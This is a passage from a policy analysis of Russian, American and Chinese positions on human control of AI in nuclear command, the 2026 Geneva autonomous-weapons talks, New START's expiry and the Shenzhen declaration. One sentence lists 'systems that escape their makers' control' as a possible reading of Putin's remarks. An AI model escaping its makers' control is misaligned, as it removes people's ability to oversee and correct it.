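States would report on their own compliance, and a state that ignored the code would face no penalty. Mizin's complaint about informal arrangements applies fully here. Moscow also objects to where such rules come from. According to Kozyulin, it complained that a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on military AI imposed criteria for "responsible use" and cited initiatives by the European Union and the G7. Moscow believes regional initiatives should not become the basis for universal rules.

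Washington's enthusiasm has faded too. CIGI points to the 2025 National Security Strategy, in which the US vows to dominate autonomous weapons, and to a January 2026 Pentagon memo on speeding up AI adoption.

### A human control commitment

The most widely supported proposal is a commitment to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. Mizin wants experts to consider ruling out launch procedures that would exclude people and use nuclear weapons automatically on an AI system's decisions and commands. The global commission likewise proposed that states never let AI authorise a nuclear strike. Mizin cites an article from an American arms control journal when discussing the idea, so the Russian and Western versions are not independent.

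The wording would determine whether a rule covered Perimeter, which does not require AI but, in Topychkanov's description, could start a launch without anyone's approval. A ban on letting AI authorise a strike would not affect such a system, while a rule that a person must approve every launch would prohibit its fully automated mode. Mizin's wording mentions both the exclusion of people and the role of AI, so it is unclear whether it would cover Perimeter.

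Nobody could verify the commitment completely. A government could describe its procedures or show visitors a command post, but it could not prove that its software had no other mode for wartime. But compliance might need little policing, because leaders have their own reasons not to hand such a decision to a machine. The promise is therefore easier to believe, but it would also change little.

The main objection to agreement that leaders should make the final decision is that it covers only the last step. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes such agreement but warns that AI elsewhere in the command system could give leaders false confidence in their information. Stefanovich had the same worry in 2019.

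A stronger commitment would therefore have to cover early warning and intelligence. It might, for example, require officers to confirm an attack through a source that does not depend on the same software. Governments could discuss such a rule in general terms, but checking compliance would mean opening some of their most secret systems to inspection.

### Why Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons

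Governments have debated human control at greatest length in talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. The convention does not deal with nuclear command, though some of the weapons under discussion could be used against nuclear forces. Klare reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that eight years of talks had ended without a conclusive agreement at the convention's review conference in December 2021.

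Russia has given much the same reasons for years. In November 2023 it was one of five states to vote against a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, while 164 voted in favour. Kozyulin quotes the Foreign Ministry as saying that the sponsors had ignored the use of these weapons for legitimate defence, and that international humanitarian law already applied to them in full and needed no adaptation. The ministry saw no grounds for negotiating a binding agreement or for a moratorium.

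The Russian delegation had also argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than human operators and reduce unintended strikes on civilians. It listed the operator's mental and physical state and his moral and religious convictions among the sources of harmful error. Including convictions is strange, because they may also lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order. An American paper of 2018 similarly argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, though Kozyulin's summary of it does not mention the operator's beliefs.

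Kozyulin shares much of the official view. He thinks autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, that human control may be indirect, and that each state should choose the form that control takes. But he would require operators to be able to stop an attack in an emergency, and he leaves open whether new binding rules are needed.

He also points to practical obstacles. Radio links have limited capacity and an enemy can jam them, which presumably gives armed forces a reason to let a drone finish its attack on its own. Another obstacle is defining what to ban. His examples include air defence systems, cruise missiles and even the Topol-M intercontinental missile, so a carelessly drafted ban might cover weapons that have been in service for decades.

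The argument from existing law is weaker than it looks, because the law requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants but does not specify how reliably a program must do so or who should test it. The ministry's stated reasons for opposing a treaty also do not depend on verification, so Moscow could keep opposing one on the same grounds even if engineers found a way to inspect software.

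### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. An expert group had finished three years of preparatory work in September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the group's report as significantly watered down, but found that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

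The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta relayed a Washington Post report that delegates had deleted the draft's requirements that AI systems work predictably and reliably, and that people check targets chosen by an algorithm before an attack. The Post reportedly attributed the removal of the human-control passages to Russia and the United States. Other media traced the claim to the head of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, so it came from one side of the dispute.

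In October a senior Foreign Ministry official told Interfax that Russia did not support radical states that wanted an "instant ban", according to Infox. Most supporters of a treaty wanted a slower process. The leading proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

On the opening day, RT carried a statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, deputy head of the ministry's arms control department, who said the time had not come for new restrictions or prohibitions. He hoped the expert group would receive a new mandate that took account of every party's position. The conference meanwhile stalled in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

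*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Magnus Løvold (2026), gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, and some of his information came from conversations in the corridors. He reports that a clear majority backed the 2028 proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed its main provisions as disputed, and someone had proposed to "consider and formulate" rules instead of negotiating them.

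On Friday night the majority made one concession after another. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning, delegates had a text that left its legal force to be decided later but still included a promise to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

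The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its content or legal status. Kommersant described the result as a postponement until 2028 and listed Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also held the United States and Russia responsible. Either country can block a binding text later, because the convention works by consensus.

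In Geneva, Russia would not accept even the word "restrictions" in a text whose legal force was still undecided. This suggests that it is unlikely to accept Mizin's proposed limits on new conventional weapons. The Geneva outcome is poor evidence of whether Russia would accept a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, because it would give up much less by doing so than by accepting rules on the drones it uses in Ukraine.

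## What part has AI played in talks between Moscow and Washington?

AI has played only a small part in talks between Moscow and Washington. Russian and American officials have raised it since 2021, but the two governments have published no agreement on it and seem never to have held talks solely about it. They came closest in November 2026, when negotiators from Russia, China and the United States reportedly discussed limits on AI in nuclear command before a summit in Shenzhen. The declaration the three leaders then issued does not mention AI.

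### The dialogue of 2021

In February 2021 the two governments extended New START to February 2026, the longest extension the treaty allowed. At a summit in Geneva that June, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to begin a dialogue on strategic stability to prepare for later arms control. The Americans wanted a future agreement to cover all nuclear warheads, including short-range ones, and new Russian weapons such as Poseidon. Russia proposed a "security equation" that would cover conventional as well as nuclear arms.

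The equation had no separate place for AI, but in 2021 Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff and Russia's most senior officer, included AI among the matters bearing on strategic stability. Savelyev and Alexandria's veteran specialists apparently left it off their list that same year. Gerasimov's including AI doesn't mean that Russian diplomats had a proposal about it, and Moscow does not appear to have said what it wanted the Americans to do about AI or what it would do in return.

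Delegations led by Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov and US Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman met in Geneva in July and September 2021. At the second meeting they agreed to set up two working groups, one on the principles and objectives of future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second group's title was broad enough to cover AI, as well as cyberattacks and long-range conventional missiles, but the groups had little time to work. By January 2022, when Ryabkov and Sherman met again, Russia had massed troops near Ukraine and was demanding guarantees against NATO's expansion. Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

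### Human control statements in 2022 and 2024

Five months into the war, Britain, France and the United States made the first joint commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised to keep people in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use these weapons. The word "informing" makes the commitment demanding because it covers early warning and intelligence, where Stefanovich feared that officers might come to see events only through a machine's conclusions. "Involvement" is a much looser requirement, since even an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is involved.

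Russia did not join the commitment and does not appear to have made a comparable one. Its published policy on nuclear deterrence reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but leaves open what software may do before he decides or, as with Perimeter, after he has given an order in advance.

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia arms control talks without preconditions. He included keeping a "human in the loop" among the steps that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT could take together. Moscow refused to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, publicly confirmed the refusal in January 2024 and blamed American policy towards Russia, including support for Ukraine. Washington raised the idea again in May 2024, when Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited Russia and China to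 match the 2022 commitment.

China did so in part when Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is narrower than that of 2022 because it covers only the decision, not the information on which leaders would base it. Russia was then the only one of the five powers outside any such statement, and it again offered no public equivalent.

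Russia's reasons can only be inferred, and the public record does not favour any one explanation. Lavrov's refusal concerned relations with Washington as a whole, so it is weak evidence of what Russia thinks of human control. Moscow may also have seen the 2022 paper as a Western attempt to set standards for others, which is how it later treated a UN resolution on military AI. Or the General Staff may not have wanted to discuss Perimeter.

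The existing statements are not legally binding. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball, describes a growing consensus that machines must not replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Kimball adds that governments have not agreed on definitions or ways to hold one another to account, and have not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle. He wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such barriers would add a technical safeguard to the commitment, but each side would have to tell the others something about how its command system works.

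### New START expires

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, ending its part in inspections and data exchanges, although Moscow said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a line-by-line commentary for Newsweek, notes that this left the world's two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in over half a century.

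AI did not cause the talks to fail. A November 2026 paper from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs institute, attributes the failure mainly to the war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough, given China's nuclear build-up.

The expiry does change what a government can do if it fears that AI will expose its forces. In the earlier example of 150 mobile launchers, 138 survived when the attacker found 10 per cent of them, and 90 survived when it found half. To have 138 survivors in the second case, the owner would need 230 launchers (138 divided by 0.6), so it would have to build 80 more and arm them with 320 warheads. This assumes that the attacker has enough weapons for the additional targets. The owner can now add those warheads to its arsenal, whereas a treaty ceiling might have forced it to take them from submarines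 or silos. The other side may respond with more warheads of its own.

The two governments also lost New START's consultative commission, where either side could raise the appearance of a new kind of strategic offensive arm. Diplomats could have discussed Poseidon there, but an AI program for finding launchers would have been harder to fit into its agenda.

### Moscow's terms in 2026

On 23 June 2026 Ryabkov told reporters at a conference in Moscow that Russia had noticed "certain signals" from the United States about discussing aspects of strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he said that no such dialogue was under way and that it would first require marked changes in American policy towards Russia, which he did not see. He also repeated that Britain and France would have to take part in any talks on the subject.

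By the autumn Moscow sounded a little more interested. RT reported that Ryabkov said on 20 October that Russia was paying attention to public American signals on arms control, including some from the highest level. Shortly before, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said that Moscow and Washington would take European nuclear arsenals into account in their dialogue on strategic stability. Neither report of Ryabkov's remarks mentions AI.

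Ryabkov did address AI directly when someone at another Moscow conference asked whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security amid competition over the technology. He replied that recent work on nuclear deterrence would protect the country "for decades to come", according to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*. He also warned that the West might make a fatal mistake by underestimating Russia. An official in his position has reason to sound confident in public, so his answer is weak evidence of what Russian planners think. Taken at face value, though, it implies that AI will not deprive Russia of its ability to retaliate, and a government that believes this has less reason to hurry into talks on AI.

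Putin spoke with more urgency on 1 October at the annual meeting of the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum. Life.ru reported that he called the limits on using AI in security "a question of humanity's survival" and asked for an honest, professional international discussion of the problem. He did not propose a forum for it or a rule, and he was talking about warfare in general, which he said AI was making more effective and more destructive.

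### Before the Shenzhen summit

On 11 November 2026, the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published the first report of negotiations on AI and nuclear weapons that included both Moscow and Washington. Putin, Xi and Donald Trump were expected to meet a week later in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed the report. After the war in Ukraine and the denuclearisation of Korea had largely dropped off the agenda, the negotiators had narrowed it to areas of possible consensus and were concentrating on guardrails for AI in nuclear command.

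Kommersant's *SCMP Learns of Talks Between China, Russia and the US on AI* (2026) described the aim as an agreement to control the use of AI "in the nuclear sphere". That phrase could cover targeting or missile guidance as well as nuclear command. Both reports rely on the same article and its unnamed sources, so they don't confirm each other.

AI may have become a subject partly because the older subjects were blocked. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said Trump planned to raise nuclear weapons with the other two leaders. Peskov confirmed that Russia was ready to talk about nuclear disarmament, but said China opposed putting it on the agenda. Two days before the summit, InoSMI, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, carried another article from the Hong Kong newspaper, warning that Trump's plans for the Golden Dome missile defence could deepen distrust among the three.

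### The declaration of 19 November

Xinhua's full English text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has an introduction and four numbered points. In the introduction, the leaders commit to "maintaining strategic stability and international security", without defining either. The first three points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

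The declaration contains nothing about AI, including in its fourth point. The Kremlin also published the declaration, and the main provisions RIA Novosti picked out from the Russian version match the same four points.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the sentence about nuclear war in Geneva in 1985, and the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it on 3 January 2022. As Croucher points out, Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. The promise of a dialogue is newer, but it has no date, place or agenda. Croucher, who is scathing about the whole document, contrasts it with the 1987 summit, when Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed a finished agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals.

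Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the three leaders announced no plans for the arms control talks Trump had long sought. Putin acknowledged at his news conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

### What the leaders said about AI

Putin told reporters that the three had discussed the opportunities and threats created by AI's development, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. RT quoted him more fully, including his remark that everyone had broadly agreed on the need to watch "certain areas" of AI's use to prevent threats to security. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were a good thing, Reuters reported.

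None of these remarks refers to nuclear command. "Certain areas" could mean nuclear weapons, but could equally mean cyberattacks, terrorism or systems that escape their makers' control. Trump's comment was about China and did not specify a military use. The reported negotiations are therefore the only evidence that the three governments discussed AI in nuclear command.

Putin spoke about AI again a week later, on 26 November, but did not clear this up. RIA Novosti reported him as saying that AI could become an even more powerful tool in human hands, both for creating things and for doing harm, including military harm. The business news agency Prime quoted him the same day as saying that the summit in Shenzhen had discussed broad international cooperation on using AI. He meant the APEC summit, which was much larger than his meeting with Trump and Xi.

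Several things could explain why AI is missing from the declaration. The newspaper's sources may have exaggerated how far the talks had got. The negotiators may have agreed in principle but failed to settle the wording, which is plausible because the 2022 and 2024 statements differ over how much of the command system they cover. Or the three governments may have left AI for the promised dialogue. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said they would keep coordinating at working level, and a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" could include AI. None of the three governments has publicly confirmed any of these explanations.

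The omission is still surprising. The United States and China had agreed in 2024 on a sentence about human control, so the three countries could have repeated it with Russia added. Trump may not have wanted to reuse Biden's text, and Russia may not have wanted to sign a text that others had written. Moscow's resistance that week in Geneva to negotiations on autonomous weapons suggests at least that it was wary of commitments on military AI, though the discussion there mainly concerned conventional weapons.

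### Does AI make an agreement easier or harder?

The paper from Perry World House argues that governments may find it easier to agree on AI and nuclear weapons than on other nuclear matters or other uses of AI. According to the paper, concern about military AI has given governments a reason to cooperate and has already led to modest progress outside the usual arms control formats. Rebuilding the old treaties would be much harder with three major nuclear powers instead of two. The paper therefore suggests that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on the interest in AI.

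A commitment to human control is worth taking seriously partly because it does not depend on the size of anyone's arsenal. China, which has more than 600 warheads by Croucher's figure, rejects three-way reductions because Russia and the United States have far more. It could still promise to keep people in charge of its weapons on the same terms as the other two. The other subjects the three governments might discuss all require some comparison of forces.

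| Subject | Who wants to discuss it | Obstacle | Depends on comparing forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions by all three powers | United States | China's arsenal is much smaller | Yes |
| British and French weapons | Russia | Neither country was at Shenzhen | Yes |
| Missile defence | Russia and China | The United States is pursuing Golden Dome | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear use | Reportedly all three in November 2026 | No agreed definition, and no Russian commitment so far | No |

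The obstacles in the first three rows have been growing. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal, which gives Moscow another reason to insist on counting it. Adding countries also means negotiating a balance for each pair of states. Two states have one pair, three have three, and five have ten, though allies such as Britain and France would hardly count their forces against each other.

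A US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which no president can expect without support from both parties. Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and the leader of the Senate Democrats called the Shenzhen meeting "a historic embarrassment". A political declaration on human control would need no vote, but a later president could drop it just as easily, which is Mizin's objection to informal arrangements.

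Perry World House also responds to the objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would deal with military practices that will take years to settle. Russia's experience with large command networks supports this, since the Defence Ministry spent two decades trying to build them. The war in Ukraine fits the argument less well, since all six Russian force groupings were using the Svod information services by September 2026. Nuclear command probably resembles the large networks, because nobody can improve it through daily use in combat.

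The other objection is that private companies develop most AI and are not parties to agreements between states. The paper treats this as an advantage because commercial testing standards are partly public, so diplomats can refer to them more easily than to secret programmes. This approach would work better between Washington and Beijing than between Washington and Moscow. Russia has few leading AI companies and has objected to universal rules based on other countries' initiatives, so it might regard a commercial standard as another rule written by its rivals.

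Russia is not central to the paper's argument. The project is meant to produce proposals that Beijing could accept as a leader in AI alongside the United States, and it groups Moscow with the "other nuclear powers" whose views also count. Yet an agreement without Russia would exclude one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and the country with the best-known system for automated retaliation.

The main obstacle to talks between Moscow and Washington has been Russia's unwillingness to hold them, rather than their subject. Russia turned down the American offer in 2023 because of the war, and in June 2026 Ryabkov still made talks conditional on a change in American policy. Yet at Shenzhen Russia promised a dialogue, with Britain and France absent and no visible sign of the change Ryabkov had demanded. Either Russia had softened its conditions, or it thinks they apply only to full strategic stability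 talks and not to a dialogue on nuclear risks.

AI could also lengthen the agenda. If Russian negotiators raised it as part of the security equation, they would want to discuss American cruise missiles that coordinate their attacks, satellites that look for mobile launchers, and software that helps interceptors tell warheads from decoys. Each of these involves precision weapons or missile defence, on which the two sides have been stuck for years. AI would therefore be an easy subject only if the talks kept to the narrow question of who decides, and Russia's approach to strategic stability makes that harder.

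The Soviet Union and the United States have settled a narrow question first before. In September 1971 they agreed to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and to notify each other of certain incidents. Eight months later they signed the ABM Treaty and the first limits on strategic offensive missiles. But the 1971 agreement came out of the talks on those treaties, which had begun in 1969. In 2026 there are no larger talks that a commitment to human control could accompany.

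The wording would determine how much Russia had to change. Under the 2024 formula, Moscow could argue that Perimeter already complies, because a person who activates the system in advance has made "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 formula also requires human involvement in carrying out the decision and in gathering the information behind it. Russia would find it harder to reconcile this requirement with the fully automated mode Topychkanov describes.
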